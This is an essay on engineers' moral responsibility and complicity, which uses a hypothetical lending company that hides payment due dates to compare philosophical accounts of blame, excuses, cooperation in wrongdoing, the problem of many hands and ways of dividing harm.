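# Engineers' moral responsibility for what they build, and whether pay excuses taking part in harm

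## What does it mean to hold an engineer responsible for a product?

Responsibility is the central idea of engineering ethics, the part of professional ethics that deals with people who design and build things. Engineers wrote the field's first rules themselves, in codes their professional societies drew up in the first half of the twentieth century. Whitbeck's *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering* recounts that philosophers have joined them since a national project on ethics and engineering that ran from 1978 to 1981. In many of the hard cases, an engineer designs a product, an employer sells it and a customer uses it, so several other people have made their own choices before anyone is harmed. Holding the engineer responsible means claiming that the engineer must still answer for some of what happened. Whether that claim is fair depends partly on which kind of responsibility is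 meant, because the word covers several.

The word "engineer" also needs a broad reading, because the question of blame arises for people with and without a licence. American states license professional engineers, who pass examinations and may then sign and seal the plans for a bridge or a public building. Most people who write software, build data systems or do research for technology companies hold no licence, though many have "engineer" in their job title. Whitbeck distinguishes a profession by two features, mastery of a specialised body of knowledge and the use of that knowledge for other people's well-being, and neither depends on a licence. A licence does change who can hold the engineer to account. A licensing board can revoke a licence, whereas an unlicensed programmer answers mainly to an employer and occasionally to a court.

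Technical workers have sometimes doubted that questions of responsibility concerned them. The American Physical Society issued its first code of ethics only in 1992, which Whitbeck attributes to physicists having seen their work as a discipline rather than a profession. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026), the notes for a Cambridge course, reports that when students are asked who is accountable for an algorithm, they usually say only the people who use it.

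Suppose a lending company wants its borrowers to pay late. It asks a team of 20 engineers to build software that hides payment due dates behind menus few people open. As a result, 100,000 borrowers a year miss a due date they could have met, and each pays a $30 fee, for a total of $3 million a year. The design breaks no law where the company operates. To fill the last place on the team, the company offers one engineer $160,000 a year. That engineer could earn $140,000 elsewhere doing work that harms nobody.

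### Cause, blame, accountability and duty

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated four senses of "responsible" with a story about a drunken sea captain, which *Hart on Responsibility* examines. The captain has charge of the ship, loses it because he is drunk, is sane enough to answer for his conduct, and has to answer for it in court. Davis (2010), in *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces*, lists nine senses and says the list is not exhaustive. Arguments about engineers rely mainly on four ideas.

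Causing a harm is the weakest sense of being responsible for it. A storm can be responsible for a flood in this sense, though nobody blames it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion, having had no reason to expect one. That person caused the explosion but may well not be to blame for it. In the lending case, the engineer who wrote the payment screen is among the causes of every fee, as is the company that supplies the electricity.

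Calling the engineer blameworthy adds a moral judgement that the engineer acted wrongly and that criticism, resentment or perhaps a penalty would be a fair response. The judgement is about something already done.

Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for one's part, whether or not blame follows. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), a paper on software development, adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of it, in which an actor owes a forum an explanation and a justification. The forum may ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A regulator that asked the lending company's engineers who had chosen the menus would be such a forum. An engineer could owe the regulator a full answer and still have done nothing wrong.

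Davis's own example is a careful, sober driver who hits a cat that has run out from between two parked cars. The driver is not at fault but ought to stop, see whether anything can help the cat, and perhaps call the police. Davis treats this as a kind of liability without fault. The example shows at least that a person can owe something after a harm without deserving blame for it.

Courts sometimes hold one person to account and leave others alone. Chiodo discusses the death of Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The courts put the whole fault on the human safety driver and none on Uber, which had been testing the car. Chiodo then asks students how they would feel if they had been on the team that wrote the algorithm and planned the safety arrangements, which the verdict does not settle. Chiodo also uses "responsible" and "accountable" a little differently from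 Bovens. The responsible person is the one whose job was to prevent the harm, and the accountable person is the one who faces the consequences when prevention fails. An engineer can easily be responsible in this sense without being accountable.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* calls a duty to prevent harm prospective responsibility, as distinct from retrospective responsibility, which involves praise and blame for what has already happened. Whitbeck considers prospective responsibility central to professional ethics. An engineer responsible for safety has to work out how to achieve it, whereas a rule against taking bribes specifies the act to avoid. Responsibility for safety has also expanded over time. Car designers now have a duty to reduce injuries from crashes, because crashes are predictable even though nobody intends them. Designers of clothes dryers likewise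 have to consider that children play inside them.

Whitbeck separates this duty from "official responsibility", meaning the tasks attached to a job. These pass completely from one holder of the job to the next, and they can include something unethical. The lending company could write "reduce the visibility of due dates" into the recruit's job description. Whitbeck holds that a person in that job still has a professional duty to draw attention to safety problems. A $30 fee is not a safety problem in the usual sense, though, and it is less clear how far the duty extends to people's money. Professional codes are relevant to that question.

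### When is blame fair?

Most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). The person must have helped cause the outcome, must have known or been able to consider the likely consequences, and must have been free to act otherwise.

Contribution alone is too weak a test, as the electricity supplier shows. The philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed a stricter one, described in an earlier version of the same entry. The act must have caused the harm, it must have been faulty because it made harm inappropriately likely, and the harm must be of the sort that the fault made likely. Hiding a due date makes late fees likely. If a borrower walks into traffic while searching the menus for the date, the software contributed to the accident, but the design fault did little to make road accidents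 likely.

Knowledge includes what a person should have known. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on moral responsibility reproduces a principle from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio that if an agent is responsible for X, X causes Y, and the relevant conditions of knowledge hold, then the agent is also responsible for Y. Here, X is writing the payment screen and Y is the fees. An engineer who has read the specification can hardly deny knowing what the screen is for. An engineer who wrote a general calendar tool and never heard what the company wanted it for has a much better case for denying responsibility.

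What an engineer should have known also changes as knowledge in the field grows. The encyclopedia's article on computing describes a programmer who released a "worm", a self-copying program, on the early internet as an experiment and saw it spread far faster than expected. Whether this was negligence was a real question at the time, but the same explanation would convince nobody today.

Freedom is the most disputed condition for responsibility. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible without having had any alternative. In his example, Jones decides on an action by himself, unaware that Black was ready to force the same decision if he wavered. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he acted for his own reasons, and many readers think that is enough for responsibility. Others doubt that the example removes every alternative. This dispute doesn't affect the recruit's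 case, because the recruit has another job available at $140,000.

Davis treats cause, rationality, choice and knowledge as considerations that make the case for responsibility stronger or weaker depending on the context, rather than as strict requirements. To show that responsibility does not require cause, he describes a passer-by who could easily save a drowning child and does not. People blame the passer-by for the death, even though the passer-by did not cause it, since the child would have drowned anyway. Against requiring rationality, he recalls reproaching his four-year-old son for breaking a promise. He uses the example of a cat to argue against requiring choice and knowledge.

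He seems right about the drowning child, so "contribution" should include failing to prevent harm that one could and should have prevented. The cat case is weaker evidence, at least about blame. The driver owes help and perhaps an explanation, but it would be odd to say the driver deserves reproach. Contribution, knowledge and freedom therefore remain a fair test of blame, provided each can come in degrees, while accountability can require much less.

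### Justifications and excuses

Austin (1956), in *A Plea for Excuses*, gave the classic description of the two main ways people can reply to an accusation of wrongdoing. They can offer a justification, admitting the act but arguing that it was right, sensible or at least permissible. Or they can offer an excuse, admitting that the act was bad but arguing that it is unfair to say baldly that they did it, because of an accident, say, or pressure from somebody else. In Austin's example of a dropped tea-tray, "An emotional storm was about to break out" is a justification, and "There was a wasp" is an excuse.

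A justification is a reason that shows an act was not wrong, all things considered, while an excuse removes or lessens blame for an act that was wrong. The recruit would be attempting a justification by arguing that the fees pay for cheap loans to people whom no bank would serve. The recruit would have an excuse if a manager had falsely promised that every borrower would also get a text message with the date, and the recruit had good grounds to believe it. Even then, hiding the date still wronged the borrowers, and somebody owes them their money back.

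Austin added that few excuses clear a person completely, and that the average one "gets us only out of the fire into the frying pan". An engineer who pleads carelessness escapes a charge of malice but still admits to a fault.

Baron notes in *Excuses, Excuses* that philosophers have had trouble agreeing on how a justification differs from an excuse, though both clear a person of something. Gardner, in *The Mark of Responsibility*, says the difference lies in the person's reasons. Someone with a justification had good enough reasons for the act itself. Someone with an excuse lacked those, but had good reasons for the belief or emotion that led to the act, like a person who wanders onto a film set, mistakes a staged fight for a real one and injures an actor in supposed self-defence. Some pleas fit either description. "I needed the money" could mean that the need outweighed the harm to borrowers,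 or that the harm was wrong but the pressure was great.

Duress is pressure so severe that it would be unfair to blame a person for giving in. Criminal law defines it strictly. New York's statute, reproduced on the New York State Senate's *Duress* page, requires unlawful physical force, or a threat of it in the near future, that "a person of reasonable firmness" could not have resisted. People who intentionally or recklessly put themselves where such threats were probable cannot use the defence. The encyclopedia article *Excuse* mentions a chiropractor who raised it after filing false medical claims, saying that a gangster had threatened to kill him if he refused. Official commentary from the Hawaii State Legislature justifies the defence on the ground that criminal law ought not to condemn what most people would do in the same position.

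H2O's *Duress*, part of an open law casebook, explains that duress is an excuse. The related plea of necessity is a justification. The moral idea of duress is somewhat wider than the legal one, since a threat can be overwhelming without being violent. It also allows for degrees. Aristotle held that people can deserve blame for what they do under threat, though less than if nobody had threatened them. The recruit is offered money and has a decent alternative, so this case is very different from the chiropractor's.

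### Helping someone else do wrong

The lending company's managers choose to hide the date, and the company collects the fees. In criminal law terms, the company is the principal, which commits the wrong, and an engineer who helps is an accomplice, who contributes to the wrong through the principal. Complicity is the accomplice's responsibility for that contribution. The labels depend on who did what. If the engineers had thought up the hidden date and persuaded the managers to use it, they would look much more like principals.

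American federal law makes a person who aids and abets a crime punishable as a principal. In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico had sued seven American gun manufacturers for aiding and abetting dealers whose unlawful sales supplied drug cartels. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the suit. Howe (2025) reports in *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers* that one problem was that Mexico had not identified the dealers, and had instead faulted the whole industry for practices that were lawful in themselves. An accusation of complicity requires a wrong that the accomplice helped with, and a general sense that an industry does damage was not enough to establish one.

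Designers can also be accused of complicity. Chiodo describes two psychologists, James Mitchell and John Jessen, whom the CIA approached in 2002 to develop interrogation techniques. Their company had a contract worth $180 million and had received at least $81 million by 2009. A civil suit against the psychologists began in 2015. They had not directly interrogated either of the two surviving plaintiffs, but interrogators had used their methods on both. In 2017 a judge let the case go to trial on whether the plaintiffs had suffered torture and, if so, whether the psychologists had aided and abetted it. The two sides settled the following month, so no court decided whether the psychologists were complicit. The CIA had already agreed to protect the company from the costs of such a suit.

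The lending case is simpler than many real ones because the practice is plainly wrong, even if it is legal. A contested industry, such as gambling or artificial intelligence, is a lawful one whose overall harm is disputed among informed people. Critics of an engineer in such an industry must show that the industry is doing something wrong before they can show that the engineer is complicit.

Chiodo warned Cambridge students in 2015, on the day of a careers fair, about the arguments that employers use to press people into work they think wrong. Engineers use much the same arguments on their own behalf. Asked by an angry borrower to defend taking the job, the recruit might offer any of these:

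- I built only a part: 19 other engineers worked on the software, and my piece could not have hidden a date without theirs.
- I was paid: this was a job, and I took it to earn a living.
- Someone else would have done it: had I turned the offer down, the company would have hired another engineer and you would have paid the same $30.
- I was told to: my managers chose the design, and it was my job to carry out their decision.
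- It is legal: the law permits the design, and it is for legislators to decide what lenders may do.

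## When does helping make someone complicit in another person's wrong?

The recruit's five replies all answer an accusation of complicity, so whether they succeed depends on what the angry borrower has to show. The example of the electricity supplier showed that contributing to a wrong is not enough to make someone complicit in it. Theologians and philosophers disagree about what else is required, and four of their accounts are detailed enough to apply to the lending company.

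### The servant and the ladder

Catholic writers have argued for centuries about what they call "cooperation in evil". In March 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned 65 propositions on moral questions. Number 51, in the English text of *Denzinger EN 1980*, a collection of church documents, concerns a servant who knowingly offers his shoulders, carries a ladder or opens a door for a master who climbs through windows "to ravage a virgin". The condemned claim was that the servant does not sin mortally if he acts from fear of considerable harm, such as ill treatment, savage looks or expulsion from the house.

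The pope rejected a defence that many employees would recognise, that they would have lost their jobs if they had refused. Flannery (2021), in *Avoiding illicit connection with evil*, points out that the servant may not want the assault to happen at all. But because the proposition groups angry looks with dismissal, the pope's condemnation of it does not settle whether a much worse threat could have excused the servant.

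Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century Catholic priest, gave the doctrine of cooperation its best-known form. He defined formal cooperation as help that contributes to the wrongdoer's bad will, and held that it is always wrong. Material cooperation contributes only to the bad action, which the helper does not intend. It is permissible if the helper's act is good or indifferent in itself and the helper has a just reason proportionate to the gravity of the wrong and the closeness of the help.

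Later textbook writers graded help by how close it is to the wrong. Immediate cooperation is part of carrying out the wrong. Other help is proximate if it contributes fairly directly and remote if it contributes less directly. A carpenter who once sold the master a ladder would be a remote cooperator, and the servant who holds it under the window is a very close one.

Flannery illustrates the proportionate reason with a receptionist who keeps visitors out of an operating room where doctors perform abortions, which Flannery considers gravely wrong. The receptionist has never thought about the matter and is just doing the job, so the cooperation is material. It might be permissible if the receptionist were a family's only earner and could find no other work, but it would be wrong if another employer would do just as well. Readers who reject Flannery's view of abortion can substitute any workplace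 where they think something seriously wrong happens.

Someone who disapproves of a wrong can still cooperate in it formally. The theologian Germain Grisez's *Formal and Material Cooperation in Others’ Wrongdoing* describes Christine, who manages an agency for temporary workers. A corporate client wants "hostesses" who will provide sexual services. Christine finds this repugnant, so she arranges for an escort service to supply them and only passes along the bills and payments. Grisez judges her cooperation formal because she intends the escort service to do its part so that she can win the contract.

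Liguori's own examples do not fit the distinction he draws. He ruled that a servant may never carry love letters to his master's mistress, even from grave fear, because doing so fosters the master's desire. Yet he called holding a ladder for a thief an indifferent act, right or wrong depending on its purpose. To resolve this, Grisez counts cooperation as formal only when the helper shares some of the wrongdoer's bad intention. Flannery thinks this is too narrow. He holds that a helper also cooperates formally by entering a situation organised around the wrongdoer's purpose, as the frightened servant does.

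Most ordinary work for an employer who does wrong will count as material cooperation on either reading, and whether it is permissible then depends entirely on whether the worker has a proportionate reason for doing it. The doctrine gives the least help on this question. Grisez acknowledges that Liguori's formula doesn't explain how to judge proportion, and that the textbook writers never agreed on how to tell proximate from remote cooperation. Flannery adds that writers in the tradition concentrate on the helper and the wrongdoer and leave out the person they injure.

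### Taking part in a joint project

In February 1945, some 8,000 Allied airmen took part in the firebombing of the German city of Dresden. The philosopher Christopher Kutz argued that there were so many of them that no single airman controlled the destruction or made a difference to it. If people are responsible only for the difference they make, then none of the airmen was responsible for the raid. Kutz found this unacceptable, and concluded in his book *Complicity* (2000) that their responsibility must rest on their having intentionally taken part.

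Lawson (2011), in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, sets out Kutz's theory. A person has a "participatory intention" when they intend to do their part in something a group does together, where their part is the task they ought to perform if the group is to reach its shared goal. In Kutz's example, one friend buys the cheese for a picnic and another buys the wine. Each is solely responsible for their own purchase, and both created the picnic together. Kutz's Complicity Principle applies the same idea to wrongs. Intentional participation makes a person accountable for the whole of what the group does together, regardless of how much difference that person made. Lawson takes "accountable" here to include blame.

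Kutz deliberately set a low requirement for counting as a participant in joint action. Stricter theories require participants to respond to one another, as two people do when they match pace on a walk. Those theories would excuse people who say they were only doing their jobs, and members of a crime syndicate whose bosses keep each member ignorant of the others' tasks.

One of Kutz's examples, about a company that makes land mines and sells them to Third World countries, comes close to the recruit's position. He considers the company's vice-president for sales, an engineer and a shipping clerk. The engineer can describe his work as "producing control modules" and need not intend for anyone to sell the mines, let alone for the mines to kill civilians. Kutz argues that the engineer still participates intentionally in the company's goal, but is less accountable than the vice-president, who cannot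 do her job without promoting the mines' sale and use.

This ranking doesn't clearly follow from the principle, since everyone with a participatory intention is accountable for the same whole. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that an onlooker might then blame any single airman for the destruction of Dresden. Lawson replies that blame varies with how closely a role commits its holder to the collective goal. The engineer has to make mines that destroy things, whereas the clerk has to get packages delivered in good order. Effort is a poorer guide to blame. A clerk who works 12-hour shifts may do more for the company than a vice-president who comes in occasionally to make a decision, but the vice-president is still more to blame.

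That seems a fair answer to Gilbert, but it doesn't address the more serious objection that Dresden would not have burned if none of the airmen had caused anything.

### Making a difference through someone else

Alexander Solzhenitsyn wrote that a courageous person may have to let a lie come into the world, but should not let it come through him. In *Complicity and Causality*, Gardner (2007) finds this remark puzzling because he thinks a wrong cannot come through a person who made no difference to it. Principals and accomplices both change what happens, accomplices by affecting what principals do.

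Suppose a client pays a hitman to kill an enemy. The death is a straightforward consequence of the payment, but the hitman is the killer and the client is an accomplice. Calling the client the killer would ignore the hitman's role as a responsible agent. Gardner draws the same line between omissions. A parent who leaves a toddler locked in the house without food for a month has killed the child. A parent who fails to stop somebody else from poisoning the child has not killed the child, but may be complicit in the killing.

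Help that the principal didn't need is harder to account for. Suppose a burglar breaks into a house with borrowed tools but would have got in without them. The number of burglaries is the same either way. Gardner replies that the lender has still contributed to one more burglary than he otherwise would have. The burglary that would have happened without his tools doesn't offset this, because he wouldn't have contributed to it. He can cite that other burglary in his defence only if avoiding it was one of his reasons for lending the tools. Gardner answers the replaceability argument in much the same way. If the burglar never uses the tools, the lender has only tried to help, and a failed attempt to help is not complicity.

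This reply may not satisfy the householder, who loses the same silver in both versions. Gardner has changed the meaning of "making a difference" from altering how much wrong happens to altering which wrongs are partly one's own. The reply also assumes that the tools contributed to the burglary. That is reasonable when the burglar used them, but Gardner then needs to explain how an act can help cause an outcome that would have happened anyway.

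### Contributing knowingly

The fourth account comes from Chiara Lepora, of the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin. Their *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a summary of their 2013 book of the same name, defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is a principal and bears full responsibility. People whose involvement has no causal effect, such as some people who pardon a wrong that is already over, are less than complicit.

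A person can be complicit in a wrong without wanting it to happen. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their book, explains that it can be enough that the person knew, or should have known, that they were contributing. An engineer who helps build an oppressive system under threat of dismissal is complicit. So is a researcher whose improved facial-recognition algorithm later contributes to harm, although the researcher may not be to blame.

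How much a contribution counts depends on several dimensions, which an assassination illustrates:

- Centrality is how much the wrong depended on the help. Someone who smuggles the rifle past security makes an essential contribution if the killing would have failed without it in every similar version of events. A back-up gunman who never has to fire makes a potentially essential one, because on some paths the killing would have depended on him.
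- Proximity is closeness to the harm in the chain of causes. Firing the rifle is closer than buying it.
- Reversibility is how far the contribution allows of being undone.
- Shared purpose is the extent to which the helper's aims overlap with the wrongdoer's.

Lepora and Goodin also consider when the contribution came, whether the helper made the plan or only accepted it, and how responsive the helper was to it. They combine all this in a formula:

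Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

"Responsibility" here is a score for how voluntarily the person acted and how well they knew both that they were contributing and that the principal's act was wrong. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint scores zero, which makes both terms zero, so the teller is complicit but not blameworthy.

We can illustrate the formula with invented scores between 0 and 1. Suppose the lending scheme scores 0.4 for badness, and the engineer who codes the payment screen scores 0.5 for contribution and 1 for responsibility. With no shared purpose, the engineer's blame is 1 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. If the engineer also wants the company to collect more late fees, and scores 0.5 for shared purpose, the total rises to 0.7, so wanting the fees adds more blame than writing the code.

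One weakness of the formula is that its second half leaves out badness. An enthusiastic accomplice to a trivial wrong, with badness of 0.01 and the maximum for everything else, scores 1.01, while a reluctant accomplice to a massacre can score no more than 1. Shared purpose would also produce blame where the contribution was zero, so the formula needs its separate rule that people who contribute nothing are not complicit. It is more useful as a checklist of what to ask than as a way to measure blame.

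Lepora and Goodin differ from Gardner over helpers who have a good justification. An aid agency may have to give supplies to a warlord to reach starving people. Lepora and Goodin would call the agency complicit even if this was the lesser evil, and would want it to admit this. Gardner would settle at least some questions of justification before deciding whether the agency was complicit, and might conclude that it was not. Both approaches can lead to the same conclusion about what the agency should do, but Lepora and Goodin's has the advantage of keeping attention on the warlord's victims.

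### Is intention enough without any effect?

Kutz's principle conflicts with the two causal theories when a person joins in a wrong but has no effect on it. Lawson, defending Kutz, imagines three attackers who each stab the same victim. In one version, any two of the wounds would have been fatal, so no single wound was necessary or sufficient for the death. Each attacker can say that their own blow made no difference. Lawson also considers someone who joins a genocide and makes every effort to contribute to the killings but fails. He holds that this person still shares the blame for what the others did.

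The stabbing is weak evidence for dropping causation as a requirement for complicity, since an act can help cause a death that would have occurred without it. The third wound presumably made the victim bleed faster. Each bomber crew over Dresden affected where and when the fires burned. One crew's effect may have been too small for anyone to detect, which is a reason to blame its members less for the result, but they still contributed to it. Causation is also sometimes the only way to identify who is responsible. Fishing crews who together empty a sea may have no joint project, so the only way to tell who shares the blame is to find out who caught the fish.

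Lawson sees a similar gap in Kutz's principle, which does not cover motorists because they do not intend to take part in warming the climate. He therefore replaces intentional participation with knowing contribution, but still denies that the individual contribution has to make a difference.

The philosopher Saba Bazargan offered a cleaner test in 2013, in a debate about which soldiers may be killed in war. A mastermind recruits five people to rob a bank, and all of them know the plan includes killing the witnesses. One recruit, J, is the lookout but falls asleep. This makes no difference to the robbery, which would have gone ahead without a lookout, and the robbers kill two witnesses. Bazargan holds that J bears some liability for the killings despite contributing nothing. Many people would agree that killing J would have been permissible if it had been the only way to save the witnesses.

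Jensen (2018), in *Complicity and the responsibility dilemma*, argues that J, the sleeping lookout, did contribute to the robbery. The other robbers believed that somebody was keeping watch, which would have emboldened them, and the mastermind presumably had some reason to want a lookout. Jensen then changes the case so that everyone, including J, knows in advance that J will be asleep, and J's presence makes nobody more willing to go ahead. In this version, it is difficult to see J as having any role in the robbery. If J still seems blameworthy, the likely reason is that J knew of the plan and didn't call the police.

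Jensen also discusses a firing squad, adapted from Kutz, in which five gang members fire at an innocent prisoner, but one of them unknowingly fires a practice round. That shooter seems as guilty as the rest. According to Jensen, this is because the shooter tried to kill someone and helped create what anyone present would reasonably have taken for a deadly threat. A shooter who knew the rifle would misfire would not seem guilty in the same way.

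Jensen has the stronger argument. Intention strongly affects how much blame a person deserves, and someone who tries to help with a wrong and fails can deserve a lot of it for trying. But sharing the blame for the harm itself seems to require having affected it or failed to prevent it. The dispute makes limited practical difference for engineers, because code that a company uses nearly always affects something. It would matter if an engineer eagerly built a screen to hide due dates and the company used another team's version instead. Kutz could hold that engineer accountable for the borrowers' fees. On Gardner's theory, the engineer is guilty of a failed attempt, provided the discarded screen did not encourage or help the others.

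### Three people at the lending company

Suppose three people work for the lending company. A designer comes up with the menus that hide the due date. A maintainer keeps the company's servers running, for the payment screen and for everything else. An objector tells the managers that the design cheats borrowers, then writes the code for it anyway. All three know what the screen is for, and all could find decent work elsewhere. The verdicts in the table are applications of the four theories, none of which was made for this case.

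| Account | Designer | Maintainer | Objector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic doctrine | Wrong: formal cooperation | Remote material cooperation, which a modest reason could justify | Wrong, whether formal or material |
| Intention to take part (Kutz) | Complicit, near the centre | Complicit at the edge, if keeping the servers up is a part in the scheme | Complicit |
| Difference through the principal (Gardner) | Complicit | Contributes, and has to justify it | Complicit, unless the code was written to prevent something worse |
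| Knowing contribution (Lepora and Goodin) | Complicit, or a co-principal | Complicit, with very little blame | Complicit, with less blame than the designer |

The designer's case is easy to judge because the designer set out to hide the date, and the managers' approval does not change that. The only disagreement is over whether "accomplice" is too mild a word. Lepora and Goodin count people as co-principals if they make a wrongful plan their own and help carry it out. The designer fits that description at least as well as the managers do.

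Objecting does not clear the objector on any of the four accounts. It shows that the objector doesn't share the company's purpose, which lowers the blame in Lepora and Goodin's formula from 0.7 to 0.2 on the invented scores. It also means the objector can't plead ignorance. The Catholic writers would probably disagree with each other about how to classify the case. Grisez treats a secretary who types letters containing lies as an immediate material cooperator, and the objector's position is similar. Flannery would be more likely to compare the objector to the servant with the love letters, whose cooperation is formal. The classification makes little difference here, because someone who could get a decent job elsewhere has a weak reason to stay and write the code. The objector would have a much better defence on Gardner's theory if they stayed to get the date moved one menu closer to the front,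 and it was moved.

The choice of theory matters much only for the maintainer. A purely causal test makes both the maintainer and the power company complicit, because the scheme needs servers and electricity. Under Kutz's test, the answer depends on how we describe the maintainer's job. "Keeping the company's systems running" has its own purpose, whatever appears on the payment screen, while "keeping the payment screen online so that the fees come in" is a part in the scheme. Lepora and Goodin's formula, with the maintainer's contribution set at 0.05, gives a score of 0.02, a tenth of the objector's. The Catholic doctrine requires only a modest reason, and an ordinary need to earn a living might be enough.

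The maintainer's help could quickly stop being remote. If the managers asked for the due date to appear on the front page while a regulator tested the site and to disappear afterwards, a maintainer who made the change would be helping to hide the wrong and keep it going.

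## Does building only one part reduce responsibility?

The recruit could truthfully tell the angry borrower that 19 other engineers worked on the software. Lepora and Goodin's formula lowers the blame for a small contribution, but it doesn't specify how to measure one person's contribution to something 20 people built. If each engineer's contribution were a twentieth, a company could make its engineers nearly blameless for almost any wrong by hiring a large enough team.

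### Many hands

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people each contribute to a harm. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, raised it about government, where so many officials influence a policy that it is hard to say whose policy it was. Thompson thought the two usual responses, blaming whoever was in charge and blaming the whole organisation, distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official's conduct helped cause the outcome, and whether that official has an excuse such as ignorance or compulsion.

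Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that investigators could take this approach much further than they usually do. The commission on the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 declined to blame individuals, and one of its chairs later said that a list of culprits would have broken up the commission. But Thompson accepts that even after we blame everyone as far as is fair, the harm a large organisation does can exceed the sum of the individual faults. He therefore wants organisations to put particular people in charge of finding and correcting dangerous arrangements, so that those people can be blamed if they neglect the job.

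The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. Cooper, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which Nissenbaum co-wrote, return to the four barriers to accountability that she had identified:

- Many hands make it hard to see who caused a harm.
- Developers treat bugs as unavoidable, so an error no longer looks like anyone's fault.
- People blame the computer, which cannot answer for anything.
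- Software companies own their products but disclaim liability for them in the terms of use.

One of Nissenbaum's examples was the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) counts six accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which it gave massive overdoses. Nissenbaum listed at least two coding errors and a faulty microswitch among the causes. The machine also lacked hardware interlocks, which might have stopped the beam when the software failed, and the hospital was negligent in at least two cases.

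The lending software differs because it worked as intended. The company wanted borrowers to miss the date, and its records probably show who wrote each screen. The engineers can easily find out who did what, although an outsider may have trouble doing so.

In *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, van de Poel and colleagues define the problem more strictly, as arising only when we can reasonably hold a group responsible for an outcome but not any individual. The philosophers Braham and van Hees use the term "responsibility void" for a situation where nobody is responsible, and contrast it with fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of the outcome.

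A responsibility void could occur at a lender with better intentions. Suppose one engineer shortens the front page, another reorders the menus and a third shrinks the small print, and none of them could have known about the other changes. Together, the changes make the due date hard to find. If nobody had the job of testing the result, the company might be responsible even though no individual clearly is. At the actual lending company, responsibility is at most fragmented, since the engineers who read the specification knew what they were building.

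### Taking responsibility on

Davis took his title from an old vaudeville joke in which a farmer with a shotgun asks who is in the henhouse, and the thief calls back, "Ain't no one here but us chickens!" Davis thinks engineers give much the same answer when they attribute a harm to blind forces such as technology or "the organisation". He collects seven arguments for excusing engineers, including the arguments from many hands and from individual ignorance. He thinks the main ones wrongly assume that the facts of a situation settle who is responsible. People can also take responsibility by choice, as President Truman did when he said "The buck stops here".

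On this view, the problem of many hands mostly affects people trying to hold others responsible. A borrower can't tell which of the 20 engineers chose the menus, but the engineer who chose them can admit it. After the Therac-25 accidents, the manufacturer investigated and published a detailed analysis. Davis points out that engineers can accept a duty to investigate before anyone knows who was at fault. Similarly, an engineer who doesn't know what a project is for can take responsibility for finding out.

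Davis uses another joke to explain why anyone would volunteer for this responsibility. A guillotine jams twice, sparing a priest and then a lawyer. The engineer who follows, lying face up under the blade, shouts, "Stop! I think I see the problem!" Speaking up endangers the engineer, but people will trust someone like that with their machinery, and Davis argues that such trust has made engineering a well-paid profession. As evidence that engineers have accepted responsibility, he cites their codes. In 1912 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers told members to leave an enterprise as soon as practicable if they found it "to be of questionable character."

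If responsibility came only from accepting it, programmers who have never joined a professional society or agreed to a code could avoid it by declining, and so could a thief. Davis mentions programmers who say they are artists rather than engineers. He partly answers the problem by arguing that employees choose their employer and benefit from the job, so they should accept some of the blame for what the employer does. This stretches the idea of taking responsibility to cover people who have agreed only to work for a salary.

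Davis's own example of the driver and the cat suggests a better answer. The driver never volunteered to look after cats, but still owes something to the one under the wheels. Similarly, helping to cheat borrowers is wrong whether or not an engineer has signed a code. Engineers take on further duties as a profession, such as keeping records, studying failures and designing against misuse. Davis's argument explains those duties well, but the recruit's blame for the late fees doesn't depend on it.

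### Dividing $3 million

Divided equally, the late fees come to $150,000 a year for each engineer, which is what 5,000 borrowers pay. We could instead count how much less borrowers would have paid if a given engineer had refused and the company had found no replacement. Or we could hold each engineer answerable for the whole $3 million, as Kutz does for anyone who intentionally takes part. The three methods give very different results, depending on how much the team needs each member.

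| Way of counting | The project needs all 20 | One absence delays the launch by a month | 19 engineers are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share | $150,000 a year | $150,000 a year | $150,000 a year |
| Difference made | $3 million a year | $250,000, once | Nothing |
| Answerable for the whole | $3 million a year | $3 million a year | $3 million a year |

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, showed that equal shares give bad advice, even though they add up to the right total. In his example, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. Four people are ready to go. A fifth could join them or save ten other people alone elsewhere. Under equal shares, each of five rescuers would count as saving 20 miners, so the fifth should join them. The ten others would then die needlessly, because four rescuers were enough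 to save the miners.

Dividing credit equally can also understate the difference one person makes. Suppose only four people can reach the platform, and one of them could instead save 50 other people elsewhere. If that person leaves, all hundred miners die. An equal share credits that person with saving only 25 miners, which wrongly makes leaving to save the 50 look better.

The same mistakes occur with harm. Suppose 19 engineers could finish the lending software without the recruit. The recruit could instead work alone on a scheme that nobody else would build and that would cost borrowers $100,000 a year. If we divide the team's harm equally among its members, the solo scheme counts as less harmful than joining, although it adds $100,000 to borrowers' losses and joining adds nothing. Now suppose the team needs all 20 engineers and the solo scheme would cost borrowers $1 million. Equal division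 then counts joining the team as less harmful, although it would cost borrowers $2 million more than the solo scheme. The recruit should do neither, but a measure of harm should at least rank the two correctly.

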